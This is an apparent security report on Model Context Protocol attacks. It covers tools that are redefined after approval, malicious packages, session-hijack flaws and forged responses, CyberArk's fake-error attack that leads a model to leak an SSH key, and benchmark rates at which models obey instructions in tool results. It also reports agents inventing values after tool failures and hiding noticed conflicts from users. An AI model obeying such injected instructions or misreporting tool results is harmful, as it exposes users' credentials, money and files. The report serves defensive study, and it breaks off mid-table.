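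Local servers can also switch definitions without an update, as the WhatsApp server did. Schneider says the user of a local server has to install an update before a description can change, but this is true only if the installed program does not already contain the new description.

### Evidence of real incidents

Koi Security calls `postmark-mcp` the first malicious MCP server found in real use. *MCP rug pull*, a page by PolicyLayer, which sells access controls for MCP, reports no confirmed rug pull with named victims as of April 2026. It excludes `postmark-mcp` because the package was compromised on first install.

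That exclusion fits users who first installed the package after the release of version 1.0.16. They would normally have received the malicious code at once, so nothing changed after they approved it. Given the dates, they may well have been the majority. But the package did change after approval for anyone who installed a clean version in the first two days and then updated. No public report gives the number of people in each group.

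Two later cases of changed code do not depend on such a short interval. One is `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, a package that let an agent run commands on the user's computer. Koi Security reports that the package's developer published a clean version on September 6, 2025, and a malicious update on September 30, after hundreds of installs. The update gave an attacker remote control of the computer through two backdoors, one that opened during installation and one that opened when the server ran. Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* confirms that versions from 1.0.6 onwards contain the remote-control code. A Checkmarx researcher reported the package on October 1, and npm removed it.

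The other case involved an established supplier. Postman, which makes software for testing APIs and is unrelated to Postmark, publishes its own MCP server. In November 2025, a worm spreading through npm packages infected versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of the server with code that steals access tokens, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), a record in a public database of flaws in open-source software. Users who had chosen the right supplier could still receive hostile code through an update. The worm was not aimed specifically at MCP.

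*3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) describes packages with 1,600 downloads in total that opened a connection for an attacker. Their documentation disclosed that the server would connect to a specified address when it started, so these packages are not evidence of a change after approval.

There is less evidence of real attacks that use changed definitions. The campaign that Fogel reported was a genuine attempt, but it differed from the Cursor attack because it tried to add a new entry instead of altering an approved one. On August 10, 2026, a single GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated software projects within about 75 minutes, and 17 of the proposals would have added the remote server to a project's configuration. When Fogel reviewed the 23 proposals, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged, and he names no victim.

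Primary reports up to August 2026 show that attackers have put altered code into MCP packages that people had installed. They also show that at least one attacker has run a server that changes its definitions after a few calls, though no harm has been confirmed. The altered launch configuration is known only from Check Point's demonstration. None of the reports names a victim or measures a loss. This is weak evidence that nobody was hurt, since the victim of a hidden BCC may never find out and a company that does has little reason to announce it.

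### Whether hosts ask for approval again

In April 2025, Invariant Labs wrote that some clients showed a tool's description at first but did not tell users when it changed. *MCP-38* made the same claim about clients as of March 2026. In *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount*, Mello (2026) quotes the security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani as saying that the specification allows such changes by design. These are general statements, so an individual host may still notify users. However, Shaikh and Montaruli's inspection of eleven agent frameworks supports them, because a framework that never compares the new tool list with the old one cannot detect a change and prompt the user about it.

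In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested changing a tool after approval. His server first offered a harmless tool for listing the files in a folder. When the client fetched the list of tools again, the tool had the same name, but its description now contained instructions for the model to read the user's cloud credentials and pass them to another tool. The protocol did not require the client to ask for approval again. Rashidi got the same result with servers built on three different Python libraries.

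He reports that none of his eight attack techniques triggered a new approval. This overstates the evidence, because only one of the eight changes a definition after approval. The experiment confirms that the protocol does not require a new prompt, but because he used his own client, it cannot show what Cursor, Claude Desktop or any other commercial host does.

Since version 1.3, Cursor has asked for approval again when a server's launch configuration changes. This is the clearest example of a renewed prompt, because the researchers who found the flaw checked the fix themselves. Fogel recommends that clients do something similar for tool definitions, by showing the operator any change to an approved server's tools and requiring new approval before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions.

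A second prompt is useful only if it shows what the model will read. One of Rashidi's techniques hides the hostile instruction by writing it in a block of Unicode characters that are invisible in common fonts. The user sees a short, harmless description, while the model also receives the hidden text. This was the only one of the eight techniques whose instruction disappeared from the approval view. Rashidi simulated that view by removing invisible characters, and he did not test whether a model would obey the hidden text. His remedy, which is easy to implement, is for the host to display a visible placeholder for each such character or refuse the description.

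The prompt should also show the old and new descriptions side by side, so that a user who approved `get_balance` months ago does not have to remember the old one. But the change to `postmark-mcp` would not have triggered this prompt, because the added line of code left the tool's definition unchanged.

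## Forged responses through a stolen session

An attacker can mislead an agent without a hostile tool if a legitimate server mixes up its clients. Before July 2026, many servers identified each client by a session ID. Anyone who obtained another client's ID could send requests under it. Some servers sent the response to the other client, whose model treated it as the response to its own request.

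### Sessions and event streams before July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) sets out the rules of the November 2025 revision, the last one with sessions. When a client connected, the server could assign it a session ID, which the client had to include in the `MCP-Session-Id` header of every later request. The server could end the session at any time, and the client would then have to start a new one. The ID identified a request's session but was poor evidence of who sent it, because anyone who learned the ID could use it.

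Servers could also use server-sent events (SSE), a web standard for sending a series of messages over one open connection. In the original HTTP transport of 2024, the client opened one long-lived stream and received an address containing its session ID. The client sent all its requests to that address, and the responses arrived on the stream. The session ID therefore determined which client received each response.

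Streamable HTTP replaced the HTTP+SSE transport in March 2025 and returns each response on the connection that carried the request. Until July 2026, the client could also open a separate stream for messages unrelated to any request, such as a notice that the tool list had changed.

Connections sometimes break, so servers could number the events on a stream. An event with the bank's answer might look like this:

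```
id: stream7-3
data: {"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"result":{ ... }}
```

The first `id` is the event ID, which marks a position in the stream. The second is the JSON-RPC id of the client's call. If the connection broke, the client could send the last event ID it had received in a `Last-Event-ID` header, and the server could send the messages that followed. The specification calls this replay, but it is a legitimate redelivery of messages the client may have missed. The server was not allowed to redeliver messages from a different stream.

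### CVE-2025-6515: a memory address as a session ID

Oat++ is an open-source framework for building web applications in C++, and oatpp-mcp is its add-on for MCP servers. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), a report by the software security company JFrog, explains that the add-on used the memory address where it stored each session's data as that session's ID.

Two open sessions can't have the same memory address. But when a session closes, its memory is freed, and many systems soon reuse the address for a new session. An attacker could exploit this reuse.

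1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions in quick succession and records their IDs.
2. A victim connects, and the server assigns one of the recorded IDs to the new session.
3. The attacker sends a request under that ID.
4. The server processes the request as if it came from the victim and sends the response to the victim's stream.
5. The victim's client accepts the response if its id matches a call that is still waiting for an answer.

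The last step is a weak barrier. The attacker chooses the id in the request and the server copies it into the response. Most clients number their calls upwards from a low value, so the attacker can send many requests with low numbers until one matches. (JFrog calls these numbers event IDs, but an MCP client matches responses to calls by the JSON-RPC id.)

JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that returned the names of Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package while the attacker flooded the server with requests under old session IDs. Claude presented the package the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine response. A user who installed that package would run the attacker's code. JFrog gives no success rate for the attack.

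The forged response in this attack is unusual because the server itself produced it, and it was false only as an answer to the victim's question. It reached the victim through the victim's own connection, so TLS would not have exposed it. The server's digital signature would not have either, unless the signature also covered the victim's request.

This limits the attacker to responses that the server will give to some request. With a tool like `get_balance`, the forged response might be the balance of a different account. A tool that fetches any web page the caller names would give the attacker much more freedom, because the attacker could write the page.

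### Severity and the missing fix

The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.8 out of 10. According to the GCVE (2025) record, an attacker needs no account on the server, but the attack is complex and depends on some action by the victim. The potential damage to data accuracy and service availability is high. The record lists no loss of confidentiality, which fits the mechanism, since the responses go to the victim and not to the attacker.

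The attack works only if the server uses the SSE transport and the attacker can reach it over the network. A server that communicates through standard input and output is not at risk. The attacker also has to hold an ID that the server assigns again, and has to deliver a response while the victim is waiting for one.

There is no sign of a fix. JFrog's advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), lists all versions as affected and offers no mitigation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-42788* (2025), a vulnerability database entry last updated in January 2026, has no information about a corrected version, and the GCVE record still listed none in November 2026. The developers may not be maintaining the add-on. According to repository data in Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/oatpp/oatpp-mcp*, they last changed the code on December 13, 2024, four days after creating the project and ten months before JFrog published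 the flaw.

The number of exposed servers is probably small. The project had 46 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when the flaw became public. The flaw matters more as an example, because better-known MCP software later turned out to have similar problems.

### A malicious event in a shared queue

A large service usually runs on several machines, with a load balancer that distributes requests among them. If the service has sessions, the machines need to share session information, and may use a common queue for messages to clients. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 security guidance describes an attack on this arrangement called "Session Hijack Prompt Injection".

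Suppose the bank runs its MCP server on machines A and B. The user's client connects to A and receives a session ID. An attacker who has obtained this ID sends a request to B, which puts the resulting message in the shared queue under the user's session. Machine A then checks the queue for that session's messages and delivers the attacker's message to the user's client.

The guidance describes two ways to use a stolen session. In one, the attacker sends a request and deliberately disconnects before the response arrives. The server keeps the response for redelivery, and the user's client receives it as a resumed response. This should not work on a server that follows the transport rules, because the attacker's request opened its own stream and the server must not redeliver that stream's messages on another. The attack can work if the server stores messages by session without recording their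 streams.

The other way is to change the list of tools, which could still differ between sessions. Suppose the bank's server had an `enable_payments` tool that made `transfer_money` available for the rest of the session. An attacker could call `enable_payments` under the user's session ID. The server would send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message, and the user's client would fetch the new list. The agent could then move money, although neither the user nor the model had asked for that ability.

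This method avoids the matching problem because a notification has no JSON-RPC id to match. A scan of the new definition would find nothing suspicious, because the bank wrote it. A host would alert the user only if it asked for consent to each new tool. To exploit the tool through the agent, the attacker would still have to get the model to call it, for example with an instruction in a payment reference.

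If the server accepts a session ID as proof of identity, an attacker who has the ID can call `transfer_money` directly, which the guidance calls impersonation. This is simpler than injecting a message into the user's session, but injection is more useful when the attacker wants something the bank's server cannot provide, such as the user's files or access to another company's tools.

The guidance presents these attacks as possibilities and cites no incident.

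### Random IDs, user binding and verification

The security guidance requires servers to use secure session IDs that an attacker cannot predict. JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of randomness. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker would need more than a billion trillion years on average to find a particular ID of that length. Random IDs would have prevented the attack on oatpp-mcp. JFrog says the add-on violated a protocol requirement, but the requirement is in the separate security guidance, and the November 2025 transport page only recommends secure IDs.

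Random session IDs do not stop an attacker who copies an ID from a log file or an unprotected network, so the guidance also recommends binding each session to a user. The server stores the session under the key `<user_id>:<session_id>` and takes the user ID from the access token that the client received at login. If an attacker logs in with a different account and presents the stolen session ID, the server looks under the attacker's user ID and finds no such session.

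Binding the session to a user is the most useful of these measures against a stolen session ID; unfortunately, the guidance only recommends it. But a server without a login has no user to bind the session to, and an attacker who also steals the access token can still pass as the user.

Servers that use authorization must verify every incoming request, and no server may use a session ID as authentication. This prevents an attacker without valid credentials from using a stolen ID. The server must also check that the credentials belong to the user who opened the session. The official Python SDK for MCP did not do this until 2026.

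### Later flaws in the official software kits

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes the Python flaw, CVE-2026-52869. The kit checked the access token on each request but then looked up the session by its ID alone, so a client with a valid login could send requests in someone else's session. The flaw affected the kit's SSE transport from its first release and Streamable HTTP from version 1.8.0.

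With SSE, the response went to the victim, as in the oatpp-mcp attack, while with Streamable HTTP it went back to the attacker. The kit generated its session IDs at random, so the attacker had to obtain one by means other than guessing. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw by recording who had opened each session. If someone else uses the ID, the server gives the same "not found" response as for a session that doesn't exist, so the attacker cannot confirm that the ID is real.

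Companies whose users all connect through one shared application need to take some care with the fix. The kit can identify individual users only if the company's token checker passes on their identities. Otherwise, it separates applications from each other but not the people who use the same application.

The official Ruby kit had two related flaws. The earlier one, CVE-2026-33946, let an attacker intercept tool responses but not forge them. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) explains that the kit kept only one stream for each session. If an attacker opened a second stream with the victim's session ID, it replaced the first, and the attacker received the responses meant for the victim. The advisory says the victim gets no indication of this, but in its demonstration the victim's client displayed a disconnection message, which a user might well dismiss as a network fault.

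Version 0.9.2 fixed this flaw in March 2026, but the Ruby kit still did not check who owned a session. Mondoo's *GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv* describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-67431, in which an attacker with a stolen session ID could send a tool call, and the server would run the tool and send the response to the victim's stream. This is the same forgery as in oatpp-mcp, except that the attacker has to steal the ID. The tool call itself might also do harm, such as deleting a file or sending a message. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026), all versions before 0.23.0 have the flaw, so anyone who installed only the March fix was still exposed.

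| Flaw | Software | Who receives the response | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6515 | oatpp-mcp | The victim receives the response to the attacker's request | 6.8 | No version listed |
| CVE-2026-33946 | Ruby kit | The attacker receives the victim's responses | 8.2* | 0.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-52869 | Python kit | The victim (SSE) or the attacker (Streamable HTTP) receives the response to the attacker's request | 7.1 | 1.27.2 |
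| CVE-2026-67431 | Ruby kit | The victim receives the response to the attacker's request | 8.2 | 0.23.0 |

\* This score uses version 4.0 of the scoring system. The others use version 3.1.

The scores are a poor guide to which flaw is most dangerous. The attack is scored as complex for the Python flaw and simple for CVE-2026-67431, although both require a stolen session ID. The Python score also reflects the attacker's need for a login. None of the three advisories for the official kits mentions an attack on real users.

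The March 2026 advisory on the Ruby kit found that only two of the ten official kits, those for C# and Go, bound sessions to users. Most of the others checked only that a session with the given ID existed, and their documentation did not clearly explain how developers could secure sessions themselves.

### What the July 2026 revision removed

The maintainers removed sessions largely to make servers easier to run. Under earlier revisions, a company with several machines had to send each client back to the same machine and maintain a shared store of sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026, post on the release candidate). Without sessions, any machine can answer any request.

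The change also removed the features these attacks depend on. The Model Context Protocol list of changes lists the session header, the separate GET stream, event IDs and the redelivery of missed messages as removed. The protocol no longer has a session ID to steal or a way to resume an interrupted response on a different connection. The ban on changing tool lists by connection also prevents an attacker from enabling `transfer_money` for one victim's connection.

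Removing redelivery means that if a connection breaks during a call, the response is lost and the client must send the request again with a new id. If the call was to `transfer_money` and the bank had already made the payment when the connection broke, the server cannot use the id to identify the request as a repeat and may pay the landlord twice. The server can prevent this by requiring a unique payment reference as one of the tool's arguments and rejecting any reference it has already processed.

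Servers that need to keep state between calls now use handles or `requestState`, and attackers can misuse these too. In the current Model Context Protocol security guidance, a section on stolen handles has replaced the one on session hijacking.

### Servers that still use sessions

Revising the specification does not change software that is already running. Version 2 of the official TypeScript kit supports the July 2026 revision, but servers built with it still use the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The original SSE transport, which the oatpp-mcp attack relied on, also remains in the specification. The July revision marks it as deprecated, which means it will stay for at least twelve months before removal.

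Operators of older servers should therefore update the Python kit to version 1.27.2 or later and the Ruby kit to 0.23.0 or later. If a server doesn't need to keep state between requests, its operator can avoid the Python flaw by running Streamable HTTP without sessions, which the kit already offered. oatpp-mcp has no known fix, so it is safest to run it only locally, through standard input and output.

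Clients can also protect themselves when they connect to an older server. JFrog advises them to use unpredictable request ids instead of simple counters and to reject any response whose id doesn't match. The random id acts as a nonce, so an attacker who cannot see the client's request cannot produce a response with the right value. A random id does not stop an injected `notifications/tools/list_changed` message, so the host still has to ask the user about any added tool.

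## False results from a server or an interceptor

An unpredictable request id makes it hard for another client to insert a response into the user's session, but it doesn't constrain the server, which needs the id to answer and can put any text in the result of `get_balance`. An interceptor can do the same if the connection is unencrypted or passes through a gateway that decrypts it.

### Four kinds of false result

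| False result | Example | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The result gives 2,140 euros, but the account holds 140 | Nothing in the result itself |
| True data with an added instruction | The result gives the correct 140 euros and tells the model to email the account details to a stranger | A balance tool has no reason to give the model orders |
| An invented error that asks for something sensitive | The tool claims that it needs a file of passwords before it can look up the balance | The request has nothing to do with balances |
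| Text elsewhere in the conversation that imitates tool output | The user pastes in an email that contains a fake response from the bank, with a balance of 9,800 euros | The client never received such a response |

Whoever controls the server can return wrong data, instructions or invented errors. Anyone whose text reaches the conversation, such as the sender of an email, can imitate tool output. In forgery by session theft, by contrast, a real server delivers a real response to the wrong client.

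A bug can produce the same false account balance as an attacker. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) treat attacks and honest errors as separate classes of risk but argue that the line between them blurs in practice.

The false figure can also come from the model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This depended almost entirely on whether the response declared the failure. MCP servers can declare a failure with the `isError` field. A server that instead returns an empty result and marks the call as successful makes the model more likely to make up a balance. The host's log of results is therefore the first place to look when investigating a wrong answer. If the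 log contains no figure of 9,800 euros, the model invented it or took it from somewhere else in the conversation.

### CyberArk's invented errors

Kosman demonstrated the invented error for the security firm CyberArk in *Poison everywhere* (May 2025). His server offered a calculator tool called `add`, which took two numbers and a text field called `sidenote`.

1. The model called `add` to work out 2 + 3.
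2. The tool returned an error message instead of the sum. It claimed that it could not do the addition without the contents of the user's private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers.
3. The model treated this as a normal step in fixing the error. It read the file with another server's tool and called `add` again with the key in the `sidenote` field.
4. The tool returned 5.

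The user received the right answer, and the attacker received the key.

The tool's description said only that it adds two numbers, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack. A calculator with a free-text field might have made a reviewer suspicious, but harmless tools have odd parameters too. The hostile message was in the server's code and reached the model only as the result of a call. A user who could read the code could have found it there, so Kosman recommends scanning a tool's source as well as its definition.

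His second example defeats that check too. A weather tool passed a date to an outside service and returned whatever the service sent back. Neither the tool's definition nor its code contained anything hostile. The outside service produced the false error, requested that the key be sent in the same field as the date, and supplied a temperature once it had the key. It could also return normal results during testing and send the error only when it detected real use.

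In this case the tool's developer may be as much a victim as the user. An honest developer could block the theft by making the tool reject anything that isn't a date. This doesn't help if the developer is the attacker, because he can write the tool to accept anything.

Kosman advises operators to watch for tools that ask for sensitive data and for unexpected calls right after an error. Unexpected calls after an error are the more useful sign, because an attacker can reword a request but still needs the model to open the file. A host that asks the user before each call would have shown a request to read a private key during an addition, but in auto-run mode nobody would have seen it.

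The post does not name the model or give a success rate, so it establishes only that the attack can work.

### How often models obey instructions in results

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of attack succeeds. They collected 304 working tools and made 405 hostile ones by altering the names, descriptions, parameters or responses of the originals. They combined these with 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, to produce 2,000 tests of 12 attack types. Each attack aimed to cause one of six actions, such as ending a running process or changing stored data. The tools actually ran during the tests, and the researchers checked afterwards whether the action had happened.

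Three of the attacks put an instruction in a tool's result. One was a false error of the CyberArk type, which said the agent had to carry out the attacker's action to get its result. In another, the result was disguised as a message from the user about a more urgent task. In the third, a legitimate tool fetched data in which the attacker had planted an instruction. The table compares these attacks with one that put the instruction in the tool's description, for five of the ten models.

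| Model | In the description | False error | Posing as the user | In fetched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 46.9% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 85.3% | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 64.9% | 91.8% | 40.0% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 39.2% | 45.7% | 20.0% |

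After its WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs suspected that models are less likely to obey instructions in tool results than in tool descriptions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. The comparison is rough because harmless tools were also available in the tests of descriptions and fetched data, but not in the other two tests. Still, the gaps are so wide that neither pattern seems to hold across models.

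Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. GPT-5's performance in the tests of false errors and impersonation contradicts this. But when a result only stated that another tool had replaced the original, GPT-5 accepted the change in 75% of tests and gave the replacement information it didn't need, such as the model's name. This message looks like an ordinary notice from a software supplier and doesn't order the model to do anything alarming.

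All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are poor estimates for current agents.

### Interception and altered results in MCPSecBench

MSB tested attackers who used a hostile server or poisoned data. In *MCPSECBENCH* (August 2025), Yang, Wu and Chen also tested an attacker on the connection. Their benchmark covers 17 attack types against users' prompts, clients, connections and servers. They ran each attack 15 times in Claude Desktop, in Cursor and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, except one that applied only to Cursor. Every attack succeeded at least once on at least one of the three. Four of the attacks are relevant to false results.

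| Attack | Claude Desktop | GPT-4.1 | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of the connection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A second tool alters a verified result | 100% | 80% | 26.7% |
| A server with a copied name returns false results | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A server turns hostile after several calls | 93.4% | 93.4% | 73.3% |

For the interception test, the researchers placed a proxy between client and server that could read, change and repeat messages. The connection had neither encryption nor authentication, so the attack's perfect score shows that the three hosts had no protection of their own, but not that an outsider can rewrite results sent over TLS.

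In the test of altered results, a genuine tool checked a file's signature and the model then called a second tool that changed the outcome. Neither encryption nor a signature on the first tool's response would have prevented this, because the alteration happened after the response had arrived safely. Cursor's figure was low because its workflow prevented some of the repeated tool calls that the attack needed, not because it was better at detecting the attack.

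The server with the copied name is the clearest case of wrong data, because there was no instruction to recognise and no secret to protect. The server reported that any file called `c.log` was safe, and all three hosts passed this false result on to the user.

The last row covers redefinition after approval, in which the server behaved well at first and then changed to leak sensitive information. Claude Desktop refused in one run, which the researchers count as detecting the inconsistency. In the refusal they show, however, it objected that a file name is not a city and so has no weather forecast. This shows that it noticed a strange request, but not that it noticed the change in the server. Most of the other failures came from the format of the response.

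These scores are out of date. The tested versions are from mid-2025, and a revision of the paper reports lower rates for the altered result: 20% for Claude Desktop, 53.3% for OpenAI and 6.7% for Cursor. Each test had 15 runs, so a single run changes a score by almost seven percentage points.

### How often models accept wrong data

More recent tests use false data. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three kinds of tool: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They changed only the part of each result that contained the answer. For example, the code tool returned numbers that were wrong by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the sign reversed. They also identified the questions each model could answer correctly without any tool.

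| Tool | Accepted plausible false data | Accepted it on questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A model uses a search tool because its own knowledge may be out of date, so it is often right to prefer the tool's answer, and the first column therefore doesn't measure gullibility alone. The second column is more worrying, because these models had the right answer and gave it up. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading altered search results.

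The researchers also gave part of the search test to newer and larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each accepted the false answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without a tool, they still accepted it 33.3% to 40.0% of the time.

Errors also spread from one step to the next. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when both tools were correct, but only 20% to 26% when both returned plausible but false values. An agent that looks up a balance and then calculates how much it can spend faces the same problem.

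Models often identified a problem in their reasoning but left it out of their answers to the user. When two of the Qwen models accepted a false number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and usually contained the correct number. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned far more often than the rest, the figure was 1.5%.

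### Why a wrong balance is harder to detect than an instruction

An attacker who controls the result of a balance tool such as `get_balance` could add an instruction to send money to a stranger. A scanner might detect the instruction because balance results don't normally contain any, and the user might notice a payment they never requested.

If the attacker changes 140 to 2,140 instead, both signs disappear. The result has the same form as a true one, so it passes any check of its structure. The next action is the rent payment the user requested, to the right landlord and for the right amount, so a user who reads the approval prompt carefully will approve it.

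In the search tests, models accepted false answers more often when they were more plausible. They accepted plausible answers in 68.0% of tests, invented names and implausible values in 36.9%, and unrelated answers in 12.6%. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, a former chancellor was a plausible answer, an invented name fell in the second group, and the number 11 was unrelated. A balance of 2,140 euros would fall in the plausible group. The model might question a balance of 40 million, but an attacker has no reason to choose such an unlikely figure.

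Resisting hostile instructions does not protect a model from false data. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted almost all the attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but it accepted about half of the plausible false answers from the search tool. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap exists because developers can train a model to refuse orders from a tool, while training it to disbelieve the tool's data would make the tool useless.

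An account balance is also a harder case than most of those in the study. A model trained on facts about Laika can compare a false search result with them, but it has no such information about the user's account. In the search tests, models accepted false results more often as the questions moved from facts that never change to facts that change quickly, and a bank balance can change several times a day.

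### Text that imitates a tool's result

An attacker who cannot reach the server or the connection may try to make other text look like a tool result, as Invariant Labs did in its second WhatsApp test. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether models trust tool results more than other text.

Yang, Song and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, or as background material in the prompt. The models accepted false numbers from the code tool 40.2% of the time when presented as a tool result, 1.8% when presented as information from the user and 3.8% when presented as background material. They accepted false search results slightly more often from the user (77.4%) than from the tool (75.4%), and document summaries also showed little difference. The researchers caution that the conditions differed in other ways too, including whether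 the model had access to a tool.

Imitating tool output may therefore make a large difference for calculations and almost none for facts. The experiment did not test ordinary text disguised as a tool result, so its results give only an upper estimate of what a good disguise could achieve.

This is the only false result that a host can expose without judging its content, because the host has a record of which calls it made and what came back. If a payment depends on the balance, ordinary code can take the figure from the recorded result of `get_balance` and ignore any other balance in the conversation. This does not help if the recorded result is wrong.

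### Comparison with a second source

To detect plausible wrong data, the host needs something to compare it with. The easiest option is to ask the same server for related data. If the account held 2,140 euros on Monday and the transactions since then add up to 2,000 euros of spending, the balance should be 140 euros. This check catches a bug or an attacker that altered only the balance, but not a dishonest operator, who can leave out transactions to make the rest match a false balance.

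A second source is better if it is independent, meaning that the attacker would have to compromise it separately. If the user has a budgeting program that reads the account through its own connection to the bank, a hostile MCP server could not change what that program receives. But both sources will show the same false balance if an intruder has altered the bank's records, or if both connections pass through the same hostile gateway. Sources from two different companies are therefore not necessarily independent, and the host's developer has to trace where each figure comes from.

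The host's code should compare the two balances before the payment and, for example, stop and ask the user if they differ by more than 20 euros. Leaving the comparison to the model is less reliable, because models often noticed a conflict and repeated the false value anyway. Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Acceptance of false data fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for running code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were correct. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced acceptance in search further, to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

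These modest gains understate the value of a second source, because the extra calls went to tools whose results the researchers were still falsifying. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) is closer to the case where a good source follows a bad one. Agents that received misleading tool results throughout a task could do worse than agents that received no tool results at all. When correct evidence arrived later, performance only partly recovered. This is a reason to make the comparison before the model sees the false balance and starts to plan around it.

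A second source has several costs:

- Each check adds a call and a delay, and the user may have to pay for another service.
- Another company gets access to the user's bank data.
- Honest sources disagree. One may deduct a card payment today and the other tomorrow, so a strict rule produces false alarms and a loose one lets small falsifications through.
- If the second source is another MCP server whose text enters the model's context, it is also another place from which an attacker can send instructions. The host can avoid this by reading only the number and keeping the rest from the model.

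When the two balances differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right. The host could query a third source and accept the majority result, but for a rent payment it is simpler to stop and let the user check the account in the bank's own app. These extra steps are hard to justify every time someone asks about a balance, but reasonable before a large transfer or another action the user cannot undo. Some facts have no second source. If a company's stock levels are in a single database, a false figure from the server in front of it may go unnoticed until someone counts the stock.

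## Replay of a paused tool call

A server sometimes has to pause a tool call, for example to have the user confirm a deletion. Under the July 2026 revision, it does this by ending the call early and giving the client a record of its progress, called `requestState`, which the client sends back with the user's answer. During the pause, this record is outside the server, where someone can alter or copy it.

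### How a server pauses a call

Under earlier revisions, the server kept the call open while it waited for the user's answer. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the change, explains why this worked badly for services that run on several machines. One machine sent the question to the user over an open stream, but the load balancer could deliver the answer to a different machine, which had no record of the call. Operators needed shared storage or special routing to match the answer to the call, and the first machine had to keep the call in memory until the user answered, which could take days.

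The July 2026 revision splits the call into separate requests:

1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server returns a result of the type `input_required`. It contains questions for the client (`inputRequests`), a `requestState`, or both. The first request is now over.
3. The client gets the answers, usually by asking the user.
4. The client sends the original call again with the same arguments, the answers (`inputResponses`) and an exact copy of the `requestState`. This request must have a new JSON-RPC id.
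5. The server reads the state and finishes the job, or asks another question.

Any of the company's machines can handle the second request, because it contains everything needed to continue.

### Editing an unprotected state

The Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate illustrates this with a tool that deletes files. In the shortened reply below, which uses the field names of the final specification, `confirm` contains the question "Delete 3 files?":

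```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=",
  "inputRequests": { "confirm": { ... } }
}
```

The `requestState` looks encrypted, but it is only Base64, a public encoding that anyone can reverse. It decodes to:

```json
{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}
```

Suppose an employee, Anna, asked her assistant to delete old drafts on a company server. The server found files a, b and c, checked that she was allowed to delete them and paused for her confirmation. A malicious client can now change the step to 2, replace the three files with `payroll`, re-encode the result and send it back. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes such an edit. The server resumes at step 2 as if Anna had agreed, and deletes `payroll`, which she was never asked about. If the server checked permissions only at step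 1, it may delete a file that Anna has no right to delete.

The same weakness in a payment tool would let a client change the amount or the recipient during the pause.

### How an HMAC exposes the edit

The server can prevent this by attaching an HMAC made with a key that only it holds. MCP PHP SDK's *RequestStateCodec*, part of the official PHP kit, joins the two with a dot:

`requestState = base64url(payload) . base64url(HMAC)`

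When the client returns the state, the server recomputes the HMAC. For the payload with `payroll`, the result differs from the attached value, so the server rejects the request. The client can still read the payload, so a server that must hide the contents should encrypt the state with a method that also detects changes.

The HMAC doesn't cover the answer to the question. The client writes `inputResponses`, so a malicious client can leave `requestState` untouched and report that Anna said yes without asking her, and the server can't detect it. This kind of confirmation protects Anna from a model's mistakes only if her client asks her and reports her answer accurately.

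### Which rules are mandatory

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the page of the July 2026 revision that defines the mechanism, sets these rules for servers:

| Rule | Level | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
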